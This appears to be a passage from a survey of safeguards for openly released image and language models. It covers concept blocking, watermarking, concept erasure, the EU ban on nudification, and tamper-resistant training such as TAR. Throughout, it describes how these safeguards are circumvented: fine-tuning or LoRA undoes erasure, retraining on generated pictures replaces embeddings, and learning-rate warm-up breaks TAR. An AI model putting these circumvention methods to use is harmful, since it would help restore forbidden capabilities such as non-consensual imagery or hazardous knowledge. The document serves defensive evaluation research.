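Blocking sensitive words doesn't cover pictures whose harm has nothing to do with a sensitive word. A picture of a politician at a meeting that never took place could do a lot of damage, though every word in the prompt might be harmless. To block it, the publisher would have to foresee the particular lie. Blocking more words doesn't solve this, because longer lists make the embedding worse at its permitted uses. Wu and colleagues admit that THEMIS already blocks too much in some cases, and they attribute the loss of quality in their main results to this. They concentrated on images that wrongly get through because they consider those the greater threat, but someone selling the embedding might weigh the two errors differently.

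### What the permitted pictures give away

The tests count an attack as successful only if one image shows both the subject and the forbidden content. Wu and colleagues apply this rule to users who search for a substitute for the blocked word. Some substitutes produced fire without setting off the backdoor, but the tower was missing from the pictures, so the researchers counted these attempts as failures. That is fair if the user has no other tools. But people were faking pictures with photo-editing software long before image models existed. If the embedding draws a convincing tower in any permitted setting, a user could edit in fire from another source. The paper does not test this.

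A user could also train a new embedding on the permitted pictures in place of the missing training photos. Wu and colleagues ran a similar test when they trained the blocked embedding further on ordinary pictures it had produced, and the block survived. They suggest that the loss was small because the pictures were already close to what the embedding produces, so each update changed very little. This explanation applies only to training that starts from the blocked vector. A new embedding would start from somewhere else, and ordinary pictures of the tower contain no teapots for it to learn, so there is no obvious reason why the block would carry over.

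Results for other methods suggest that a replacement trained on generated pictures does at least keep the subject. In *Catch You Everything Everywhere*, Feng, He and colleagues (2023) trained a replacement embedding on pictures generated with a downloaded one. The replacement scored almost as high as the original on their measure of likeness (81.7 compared with 82.1). It was worse at following prompts (21.1 compared with 25.4), which might make it harder to put the subject into a new scene. They tried this with only one subject. Chen and colleagues concede that LoRAShield has the same weakness, because a determined attacker with enough computing power could train a new add-on on the protected one's output. They say they aim to make casual and large-scale misuse impractical.

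This is probably the most serious of the untested assumptions, because it affects even the subjects that THEMIS suits best. Even if a private person keeps their photos off the internet and there is no unblocked version of the embedding, anyone who downloads the blocked one can make as many good pictures of that person as they want, because a good embedding has to be able to produce them.

### Tracing misuse with a watermark

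Feng and colleagues want a sharing site to be able to tell whose copy of an embedding produced a picture. They put a watermark, a hidden number, into the embedding so that the number also ends up in the pictures. They do not try to stop anyone from making a picture.

One neural network adjusts the embedding slightly according to the number, and another learns to recover the number from the generated pictures. The researchers train the two together, running the image model during training, so that the number survives the process of making a picture. The owner of the embedding prepares many versions with different numbers. The site gives each customer a different version and records who received which. If a damaging picture turns up, the site reads the number from it and looks up the account.

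The researchers tested ten subjects on Stable Diffusion 1.5: five people, two art styles and three objects. The second network recovered all 8 bits of the number from 97.4 percent of the pictures. When the researchers instead put conventional watermarks on the training photos, about half the recovered bits were wrong, which is no better than guessing.

The 97.4 percent figure is for simple prompts. With a wide range of prompts, it fell to 83.7 percent, which is probably closer to what a site would see, since people who misuse an embedding want particular scenes. Cropping and resizing the pictures reduced the figure to 80.8 percent, and adding noise reduced it to 78.2 percent.

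In a later version, *Tracing the Misuse of Personalized Textual Embeddings for Text-to-Image Models*, Feng, He and colleagues (2025) say that the watermark is robust because it exists at the level of the concept. The results mostly support this for changes to the pictures, but they are much weaker for changes to the embedding. Two simple alterations of the downloaded vector cut the share of correct readings to 26.6 and 34.1 percent. Feng and colleagues point out that users who weaken the watermark this way also lose some of the likeness, but the loss was small, from 79.7 to about 78 on their scale.

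Eight bits can represent 256 numbers, and the researchers reserve one for pictures without a watermark, so each embedding can have 255 distinguishable customers. This is few for a popular file. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had about 430 downloads each on average, and the hundred most popular had about 14,000 each. With 14,000 separate customers, every number would belong to more than 50 accounts. Longer numbers are possible but harder to read. In a test on one subject, going from 8 bits to 12 reduced the share of completely correct readings from 98.0 to 90.6 percent.

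The site could also accuse the wrong person. With all 255 numbers in use, 2.83 percent of pictures made without a watermark matched some customer. If the site checked 1,000 pictures that had nothing to do with its customers, about 28 would match an innocent customer. A single match is therefore weak evidence, especially if the site checks large numbers of pictures from the internet.

Repeated sampling matters less for a watermarked embedding than for a blocked one. A user of THEMIS can see which pictures got past the block and throw the rest away, but a user of a watermarked embedding can't see which pictures have lost their number, because the site keeps the network that reads it. Someone who posts several pictures also gives the site several chances to read the number and check whether the readings agree.

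The watermark also holds up better against a replacement embedding. It is present in the ordinary pictures, so an embedding trained on them learns it along with the subject. When Feng and colleagues trained their replacement, they could still recover the full number from 93.8 percent of the pictures it generated. *Watermarking Visual Concepts for Diffusion Models* (2024) also tries to make the pictures poor training material. Models fine-tuned on them scored 21.7 percent worse on measures of image quality and match to the prompt. This approach resembles Glaze and may have the same weaknesses.

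Feng and colleagues share one assumption with THEMIS, that users don't have the original photos. They exclude anyone who can collect enough pictures to train their own embedding. Unlike THEMIS, their method also requires the site to be honest, keep accurate records, hold the reading network securely and become aware of the picture, which may never happen if people share it privately. The record leads only to an account, which may not have a real name attached.

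## An image model with a concept erased from its weights

A company that publishes a whole image model faces the reverse of the THEMIS case. It restricts the base model, and users bring their own embeddings, add-ons and training pictures, so the restriction has to work with inputs the company has never seen.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) wanted to remove sexual images and the styles of living artists, while several artists were suing the makers of Stable Diffusion. Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, also mention copied likenesses of celebrities. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

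The goal affects what the publisher can do. A well-known style or a famous face is already in the weights under a name, so the publisher can try to remove whatever that name produces. The user has to supply a private person's face, so the publisher can only remove what the user would combine it with, such as nudity, or make the model bad at learning new faces.

### A filter and a changed sampling process

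The first version of Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, a separate classifier that checks each picture and withholds those it classifies as sexual. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the filter did not check for violence or gore, and that its documentation was too poor for developers to understand its limits. Users can also remove any filter that ships with the weights, which makes the model unrestricted.

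*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) moved the restriction into the sampling process, the steps that turn noise into a picture. Normally the network predicts the noise twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution, which the software amplifies so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, for a fixed text that lists unwanted subjects such as violence, nudity and drug use. The software uses this prediction to steer the picture away from those subjects when the user's prompt is leading towards them.

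The researchers tested this on 4,703 prompts from real users, generating ten pictures for each. The share of pictures that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate fell from 39 percent to 9 percent at the strongest setting. The true figure may be lower, because the classifiers wrongly flag harmless pictures at about that rate. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts contained toxic language, so blocking bad words in prompts would have missed most of the problem.

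Safe Latent Diffusion doesn't change the weights, so a user who runs the ordinary sampling code has the complete original model. The method depends on the model's knowledge of the unwanted subjects, so Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such material from the training data. They also acknowledge that someone could reverse the method's steering and produce mostly inappropriate pictures.

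### Training the push into the weights

Gandikota and colleagues made a similar push permanent by fine-tuning the model. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept, and no pictures. Let w be that name, for example "French horn". The aim is a new model whose pictures x have the probabilities

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(w | x)^s.

P_old(w | x) is the original model's probability that picture x shows a French horn. Dividing by it makes a picture less likely the more it looks like a French horn, and the number s sets the strength of the effect.

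Nobody can calculate these probabilities directly for a large image model. But Bayes' theorem lets the researchers replace P_old(w | x) with P_old(x | w) · P_old(w) / P_old(x), and a diffusion model's noise predictions show how the logarithms of P_old(x | w) and P_old(x) change as the picture changes. The aim then becomes a target for the noise prediction:

target = ε_old(z_t) − s · [ε_old(z_t, w) − ε_old(z_t)].

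As before, z_t is a compressed picture mixed with noise at level t. ε_old(z_t, w) is the original model's prediction when the prompt is "French horn", and ε_old(z_t) is its prediction with an empty prompt. Each prediction is a long list of numbers. If a number is 0.3 with the empty prompt and 0.5 with "French horn", the name adds 0.2. At s = 1, the target for that number is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

Training starts with two copies of the model, one of which stays frozen, and repeats four steps.

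1. The copy that is being edited starts to draw a French horn and stops partway, which gives z_t.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z_t with the name and with an empty prompt.
3. The software combines the two predictions into the target.
4. It shifts the edited copy's weights slightly so that its own prediction for "French horn" moves towards the target.

*FlowErase-RL* (2026), which still uses ESD as a baseline, expresses the last step as reducing the squared error ‖ε_new(z_t, w) − target‖². Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 updates with one example each, whereas they report that retraining Stable Diffusion on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours.

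The researchers also had to choose which weights to change. The prompt affects the picture through the network's cross-attention layers. ESD-x changes only these layers, so it removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist and leaves other styles mostly unaffected. ESD-u changes the other layers and weakens the concept whatever the prompt says. The researchers preferred ESD-u for nudity, which often appears in pictures when nobody has asked for it.

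On the same 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues used, the original model produced 796 pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. Stable Diffusion 2.0, the version retrained on filtered data, produced 417, and ESD-u produced 134. In a separate test on ten kinds of object, an image classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 12.6 percent of pictures, down from 78.2 percent. The rate after erasure ranged from 0.4 percent for French horns to 54.2 percent for churches, where the method sometimes removed the crosses and left the building.

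Erasure also made the model worse at drawing other things. Recognition of the nine objects that the researchers had not erased fell from 78.2 to 63.2 percent on average. A larger s removes more of the concept but damages other content more. Raising s from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity that ESD-u removed from 83 to 92 percent, and increased the reduction in accuracy on ordinary objects from 7 to 34 percent.

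### What the 2023 paper claimed about users with the weights

The abstract claims that erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The introduction says only that users with the weights cannot easily circumvent it. The conclusion returns to the stronger claim, saying that the method enables "safe distribution of parameters".

These claims are reasonable as a comparison with the two earlier approaches. Someone who downloads an ESD model can't get the concept back by deleting a filter or switching to ordinary sampling code, because the change is in the weights. But the paper's three main experiments, on styles, nudity and objects, test the edited model as released, with no user fine-tuning it or trying to find another way to ask for the concept. The experiments therefore support the claim that users can't switch the restriction off, but provide little evidence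 about users who actively try to undo it.

### The name and the concept

ESD trains the model to respond differently to a name. If a prompt containing the name "French horn" no longer produces one, the model may still be able to draw a French horn from other inputs. Many ordinary prompts could describe the instrument without naming it. A user could also supply vectors directly, since the model takes a list of vectors as input, and the words in its vocabulary account for very few of the possible vectors.

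Later researchers recovered erased concepts from models edited with ESD and with several similar methods. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, measured the gap for ten kinds of object and three art styles. The team included Gandikota and David Bau, who had both worked on ESD.

| | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|
| Concept appears when the prompt uses its name | 3.6% | 1.0% |
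| Concept appears after a search for other inputs | 65.9% | 31.8% |

Judged by the first row, both versions look almost perfect, and ESD-u is only slightly better. The second row shows that much of the knowledge remained, especially in ESD-x, which changes only how the prompt influences the picture. Lu and colleagues distinguish between steering a model away from a concept and destroying the model's ability to produce it, and they place both versions of ESD nearer to steering.

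Some other methods came closer to destroying the concept. The most resistant one trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, and the same search succeeded against it 0.6 percent of the time. But that model drew unrelated things recognisably in 52.2 percent of pictures, compared with about 71 percent for the two ESD models. Lu and colleagues also found that a method can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. As with step budgets, a failed search doesn't prove that no input works.

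### Preparing the model for users who retrain it

Zheng and Yeh include training by the user in their threat model. They first showed that an erased model can quickly relearn a concept. Three passes of LoRA fine-tuning on 20 pictures raised the share of generated pictures with a recognisable erased object from 1.3 to 45.5 percent, averaged over ten kinds of object.

Their defence, IMMA, looks for weights that are a bad starting point for learning the forbidden concept. It has a two-level objective:

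maximise L(θ, φ*) over θ, where φ* is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ).

L is the training error on pictures of the concept. The publisher controls the model's weights, θ, and the user trains φ. What φ contains depends on the method. With LoRA, φ is a set of small matrices added to the model. With Textual Inversion, it is the vector for a new word, so this threat model includes users who bring their own embeddings. With DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few photos, φ is part of the model's weights.

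The inner problem simulates a user who trains as well as possible from the published weights. The outer problem changes those weights so that the user's best result is poor. Solving the inner problem fully each time would be far too slow, so the software alternates between one training step as the user and one as the publisher. The publisher changes only the cross-attention layers. Unlike ESD, this method needs example pictures of the concept.

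With IMMA, the same LoRA training brought the erased objects back in only 2.2 percent of pictures. Parachutes came back in 0 percent, compared with 91 percent without IMMA. The results for nudity were weaker. After relearning, the erased model produced 60 percent less detected nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, or 80 percent less with IMMA.

Zheng and Yeh also tested whether IMMA could stop a model from learning a particular new object from four to six photos. Protection varied considerably with the user's method. IMMA reduced one measure of likeness by an average of 37 percent for Textual Inversion, 28 percent for DreamBooth with LoRA and 12 percent for ordinary DreamBooth. For two of the ten objects, a chair and a lighthouse, DreamBooth produced a slightly better likeness with IMMA than without it. DreamBooth may be harder to resist because it can retrain the layers that IMMA has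 altered, whereas Textual Inversion leaves them unchanged.

The protection also did substantial damage to the rest of the model. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6 to 49.3 percent, on top of the damage ESD had already done. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this, and their main tests protect against only one concept at a time. A publisher who wanted to protect a hundred artists would need evidence that the damage doesn't accumulate.

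The main relearning test also favours the publisher. The user trains with the method that IMMA prepared for, on the same kind of generated pictures, and goes through them at most 20 times. Zheng and Yeh did try preparing for DreamBooth and then training with Textual Inversion, and the reverse, and they show example pictures in which the protection carried over. But none of these tests includes an adaptive attack, meaning one designed around IMMA itself.

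All of the tests also leave out the unedited model, although Stable Diffusion's unedited weights are public. The results are relevant to a publisher who erases the concept before the first release and never publishes the unedited weights.

### When harmless fine-tuning brings a concept back

Many people who fine-tune an image model have no interest in the erased concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when these people train the model on something unrelated. Its threat model excludes training on the erased concept.

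The researchers erased guns from Stable Diffusion with seven methods, including ESD and their own new method, SHACE. They then used four photos of a particular dog to teach each model to draw it. The table shows how often guns still appeared in a basic test and in a test with adversarial prompts, which are designed to bring the concept back.

| Fine-tuning on the dog | ESD, basic test | ESD, adversarial prompts | SHACE, basic test | SHACE, adversarial prompts |
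|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| DreamBooth | 24% | 51% | 6% | 16% |
| LoRA | 6% | 60% | 2% | 18% |
| Custom Diffusion | 10% | 46% | 2% | 22% |

Custom Diffusion is another method for teaching a model a new subject by changing a small part of its weights. Fine-tuning on four photos of a dog undid much of ESD's erasure. But on a different set of adversarial prompts, fine-tuning reduced how often the erased content appeared with ESD, from 47 percent to between 24 and 32 percent. Results for some of the older methods changed little in the basic test, but one of them had produced guns 26 percent of the time before fine-tuning.

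Attention heads are small units in the network that combine information from the prompt and the picture. Some heads hardly change when people fine-tune the original model. In an erased model, fine-tuning tends to bring these heads back towards their original behaviour, which would undo any erasure that depended on them. SHACE therefore identifies the 30 most stable heads and leaves them unchanged, so the erasure is made in other parts of the network.

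Li and colleagues tested this by varying which heads they protected. With none protected, DreamBooth raised the rate in the basic test from 0 to 34 percent. With the 30 most stable heads protected, the rate rose to 6 percent, but protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, kept it to 4 percent. The choice of heads made a clear difference only with adversarial prompts, and much of that difference existed before fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence for restricting where the erasure is applied, but weaker evidence for the explanation about stable heads.

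SHACE still worked when the researchers extended DreamBooth from 200 to 600 updates, and with two fine-tuning methods that they had not used to choose the heads. They say that no existing method of this kind, including SHACE, offers a general guarantee against a user who trains on the erased concept. SHACE is a defence against accidental loss, the "safety regime" that Rosati and colleagues describe. Language models built to resist fine-tuning are meant for the harder case, in which the user wants the forbidden capability back.

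### Whether the EU ban reaches open weights

Publishers of image models now also have a legal reason to restrict sexual content. On 2 December 2026, a ban in the EU's AI Act began to apply to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). The fine can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

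For adults, the ban covers realistic pictures that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A model can't check consent, and a publisher can't list every person whose face a user might add. A publisher could erase nudity altogether, but that would also block pictures the ban allows, such as nudes that depict no identifiable person.

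The ban very probably reaches publishers who release a complete image generator with open weights. According to the recitals (explanatory passages) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put a system on the market if it intends the system to make such material, or if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals add that a provider's duty to respond when people get round the safeguards depends on how it released the system, and give open-source release as an example. That example would make little sense if open releases were exempt.

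It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who publishes only a file of weights. The ban applies to "AI systems", while the scope of the amended AI Act lists general-purpose AI models separately (marked-up version from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A regulator might treat bare weights as a model that becomes a system only when someone adds the software to run it.

Under the recitals, an adequate safeguard has to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. It also has to account for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Leaving out an output filter hardly seems a significant modification, so a filter alone may not be enough for an open release, even though the recitals list filters among the possible measures. Collecting pictures and retraining the model is more likely to count as significant.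 If it does, an erasure that withstands prompts could satisfy the law even if a determined user could undo it by retraining.

Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to classify. It changes the weights, but it is so common that a regulator could call its effects foreseeable. Li and colleagues found that it can weaken an erasure even when no one intends it to. The Commission may clarify some of this in its guidelines on the ban. The draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

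## A language model trained to resist fine-tuning

A publisher of a language model may want a restriction that keeps working even when users deliberately train the model on forbidden material. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out formal conditions that such a model would have to meet. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues first claimed that TAR withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps, but reduced the claim to hundreds after other researchers repeated their tests.

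### Four conditions for a resistant model

The attacker in the 2024 framework fine-tunes the released model on harmful prompts paired with the answers they want. Let M_t be the restricted model after t of the attacker's updates, and let f(M_t) measure how harmful its answers are. A toxicity classifier could supply f. The publisher chooses a threshold φ, the highest harmfulness score it will accept. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues call a model "immunized" if it meets conditions on resistance, stability, generalisation and trainability.

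Resistance has a strong and a weak form. Strong resistance means that no amount of fine-tuning makes the model harmful:

f(M_t) ≤ φ for every t.

Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of updates:

f(M_t) ≤ φ for every t ≤ t_max.

The publisher tries to make t_max so large that the attacker lacks the resources to exceed it. If enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, as Casper and colleagues conclude, a publisher can achieve only weak resistance. A step budget B is a t_max that holds for every attack in a family.

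Stability means that the restricted model M_0 is still about as good at harmless tasks as the original model M. This is written g(M_0) ≈ g(M), where g measures ability on those tasks. The restriction also shouldn't make the model less safe in some other way, such as by making it easier to trick with clever prompts.

Generalisation is necessary because the publisher almost never has the attacker's data. A defence built with one set of toxic texts should work when the attacker trains on different toxic texts. Under a harder version of the condition, the defence should also work against another kind of harm, such as answers to dangerous questions. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues leave open how much generalisation a publisher can realistically expect.

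Trainability means that people can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Suppose the original model takes t₂ updates to learn a harmless task, and the restricted model takes t₁ to learn it equally well. Trainability requires |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε, where ε is a small number of extra updates that the publisher will tolerate.

The last condition, that the model can still be trained for harmless purposes, is optional, because a model that nobody can train is still protected. But much of the value of open weights to companies and researchers comes from fine-tuning. A hospital that wants to train a model on clinical notes and finds that it can't has a good reason to look for a way around the defence. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues expect strong pressure to bypass the defence from people with no harmful aim. Those people might publish what they find, and an attacker could then use it.

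The framework assumes that attackers have enough harmful data but can't afford to train a language model from scratch, since restrictions on a published model can't stop someone who can train their own. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues think controls on access to computing power are a better tool against attackers who can. They expect training a highly capable model to be too expensive for most attackers.

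They also advise anyone testing a defence to use adaptive attacks and to try a wide range of learning rates (the step size η), from too low to learn anything to high enough to ruin the model. Both recommendations turned out to matter for TAR.

### What TAR assumes about the attacker

TAR aims for weak resistance. In its threat model, the attacker has the complete weights and can change any of them, but has limited computing power. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit, and they exclude anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of what the model originally cost to train. The threat model covers only fine-tuning, not clever prompts.

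The main experiments try to remove knowledge of restricted subjects (biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity) from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. The researchers measure this knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent. The questions test expert knowledge needed to understand weapon instructions, on the theory that a model without this knowledge also lacks the instructions themselves. The researchers measure general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, but leave out the subjects close to the restricted one.

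### Training against simulated attacks

TAR starts by adding an ordinary restriction. Training pushes the model's internal activity towards fixed random numbers whenever it processes text about the forbidden subject, while normal training on other text preserves its general ability. In biosecurity, this alone reduced the model's score to 27.3 percent, close to guessing. The restriction did little against fine-tuning, which brought the score back to 61.6 percent on average.

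The second stage consists of 750 rounds, in which the publisher plays both sides.

1. The software saves the current weights and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, for example on biology papers.
2. At several points during this simulated attack, it measures how well the restriction is holding on a separate batch of forbidden text. It also works out which changes to the weights would make the restriction hold better.
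3. It measures how well the unattacked model handles harmless text.
4. It returns to the saved weights and moves them a small step in a direction that helps with both.

The objective is to find weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E averages over different attacks. L_TR is low if the restriction still holds after the attack. L_retain is low if the model predicts harmless text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was at the start of this stage. The two λs weight the two losses. The structure resembles IMMA's two-level objective for image models.

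An exact calculation would have to trace how a small change in each of 8 billion starting weights affects the result 64 updates later. Tamirisa and colleagues avoid this by treating the attack as if it added a fixed amount to the weights. They can then use whatever change would improve the attacked model as the change for the starting model. The approximation is crude, but it makes the method computationally feasible.

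### Why raising the attacker's loss did not work

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. The attacker's loss for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The obvious defense is to maximize this loss after the simulated attack, as an earlier method for smaller models did.

Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with maximizing the attacker's loss. The loss has no upper limit, so raising it can make training unstable. The model also learned to make the loss spike during the first few steps of the attack, but the loss then fell quickly and the attacker's training recovered.

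They had more success with entropy, which measures how undecided the model is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

The sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. If there are V tokens, H reaches its maximum of log V when all of them are equally likely, each with probability 1/V. TAR sets L_TR to −H, so training rewards the model for having high entropy on forbidden text even after a simulated attack has trained it on such text. By the end of training, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish. In a separate attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, so the model typically gave the right token a probability of less than 1 in 1,000.

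It isn't entirely clear why entropy works so much better. One possible explanation is that a model can reach a high loss by being confidently wrong, and that a few updates are enough to correct confident mistakes. The attacker's loss also has no upper limit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison used a capped version of it.

Models trained against longer simulated attacks resisted for longer in testing, but simulating these attacks takes a lot of the publisher's compute. TAR simulates 48,000 attack steps (750 rounds of 64 steps) to withstand 500.

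### The scores before and after attack

The researchers attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two in 24. The attacks differed in the training text, learning rate, batch size and optimizer (the rule that converts errors into weight changes), and in whether they changed all the weights or used LoRA. The researchers ran each attack for 500 steps and repeated it with three random seeds. The table gives test scores in percent.

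| Subject | Original model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, average | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

Four other methods of restricting biosecurity knowledge averaged between 61 and 66 percent after the same attacks, so TAR was a large improvement by this measure. The biosecurity result is the most informative because the original model contained much less knowledge of the other two subjects, so an attacker had less to recover.

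General knowledge fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. The publisher can reduce this loss by lowering λ_TR. In the biosecurity model, lowering it from 4 to 1 raised general knowledge from 54.7 to 62.5 percent, but also raised the score after attack from 35.2 to 39.9 percent.

An attack that mixed training on harmless and forbidden text had broken an early version of TAR. When the researchers added a 64-step version of this attack to those simulated in training, the score after the full-length attack fell from 58.7 to 29.7 percent. They take this as evidence that publishers can patch weaknesses as they find them. It also suggests that TAR works best against attacks similar to those simulated in training, which is a problem for a publisher who can't patch a model after releasing it.

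TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model. The score for conversation quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested trainability by fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics texts. Its economics score rose from 59.7 to 64.7 percent, while its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1 to 30.1 percent. This is encouraging, but they don't report how quickly the original model learns the same material, and the trainability condition requires that comparison. They also warn that the model may perform poorly if the fine-tuning data includes text on the forbidden subject. In the biosecurity case, some of that text was ordinary cell biology, which a hospital or biology department would have trouble keeping out of its data.

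### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the TAR team's published biosecurity model. At the time, the TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps and reported 28 attacks.

Qi and colleagues first reran three of the original attacks with the original code, for 1,000 steps. They changed only the random order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. The TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45 percent. In the new runs, the best result for each attack was above 60 percent, close to the original model's score. The published figures were within the range of the new ones, so the TAR team hadn't reported anything false, but an attacker who fails can run the same attack again.

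The TAR team investigated this and found that a bug in a widely used piece of software had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks had used the same orderings of the data as the simulated attacks in training. After correcting for the bug, they also saw large variation at 1,000 steps, though resistance over 500 steps stayed consistent in nearly all their attacks. The current version of the paper therefore claims resistance over hundreds of steps.

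Qi and colleagues then looked at how TAR defeats an attack. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the gradients, which determine how far each weight moves, are so large that the model breaks. The researchers therefore started with a very low learning rate, raised it gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, and lowered it again towards the end. With these settings, the model's knowledge came back almost every time. Gradual warm-up is a standard technique for stabilising training, so an attacker could easily have tried it without understanding TAR.

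They also found that the average result hid the worst ones. Of the 28 attacks, 20 used the same fine-tuning data with different settings, and only two used LoRA. The LoRA attacks largely broke the restriction, as the TAR team had itself reported, but they had little effect on the average. Suppose 24 attacks leave a model at 33 percent and two raise it to 60. The average is 35 percent, which looks like a success even though anyone who uses LoRA can break the restriction. A guarantee depends on the permitted attack that needs the fewest steps, and LoRA is among the most common ways to fine-tune a model.

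The test format also affected the scores. An earlier version of the TAR model scored about 25 percent when its answer was taken to be whichever of the four letters it gave the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues used Llama's normal chat format and took the answer from the full reply, the same model scored above 45 percent without any attack. The TAR team traced this to biology text that had got into the harmless training data, and the second version doesn't have the problem.

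In the most telling experiment, fine-tuning on text that left out the restricted subject still restored most of the model's biosecurity score. That text couldn't have taught the model biosecurity, so TAR must have left the knowledge in the weights. Qi and colleagues found the same with RepNoise, a defence from Rosati and co-workers, where fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Both methods were meant to remove a capability, but they seem to have made it hard to reach instead.

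### Damage that the first tests missed

Qi and colleagues found that the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 65.7 to 55.0 percent, much as the TAR team had reported. The model did far worse when it had to write out an answer.

| Test | Original model | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths problems | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Short programming tasks | 54.7% | 21.1% |
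| Harmful requests answered, first test set | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, second test set | 4.3% | 18.8% |

Much of the output was nonsense, and the second version also often gave nonsense answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The last two rows show that the model became more willing to help with other kinds of harm, perhaps because the new training weakened some of its original refusals. This model fails the stability condition on both ability and safety.

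The damage also affects how to interpret the attack results. Even with its knowledge of biology restored, a model that can't do school arithmetic would be a poor assistant for an attacker's complicated project. This offers some protection, but a publisher could get the same protection by releasing a less capable model.

### How many steps the evidence supports

Later tests mostly support Qi and colleagues. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, whose 2026 paper contains the proof about restoring the speed of fine-tuning, counted how many steps it took to score 60 percent on the biosecurity questions at different learning rates.

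| Learning rate | Steps, unprotected model | Steps, TAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | not reached in 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 126 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR easily meets its target of 500 steps. At every other rate, fine-tuning took three to seven times as many steps with TAR as with the unprotected model, but never more than 126. Some of that difference arises because the unprotected model started at 48 percent and TAR at 29 percent. These experiments used a slightly newer Llama model than the TAR paper did, which may partly explain why their results differ from that paper's. Still, an attacker can choose the learning rate, so the rows with low step counts are the ones that matter.

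Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested refusals instead of knowledge in *TamperBench*. For each attack on each model, they searched through 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without reducing the model's general ability by more than 10 percent. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the worst result was 0.76 for the published TAR model and 0.88 for the unprotected one. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only 0.18 on a test of general knowledge, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average harmfulness after attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and had no effect on the other two.

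Another test used a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful examples in the data. Tuning TAR's own settings helped here, lowering the harmfulness score on one model from 0.39 to 0.22. A defence like this might therefore be of some use against people who damage a model's safety training by accident.

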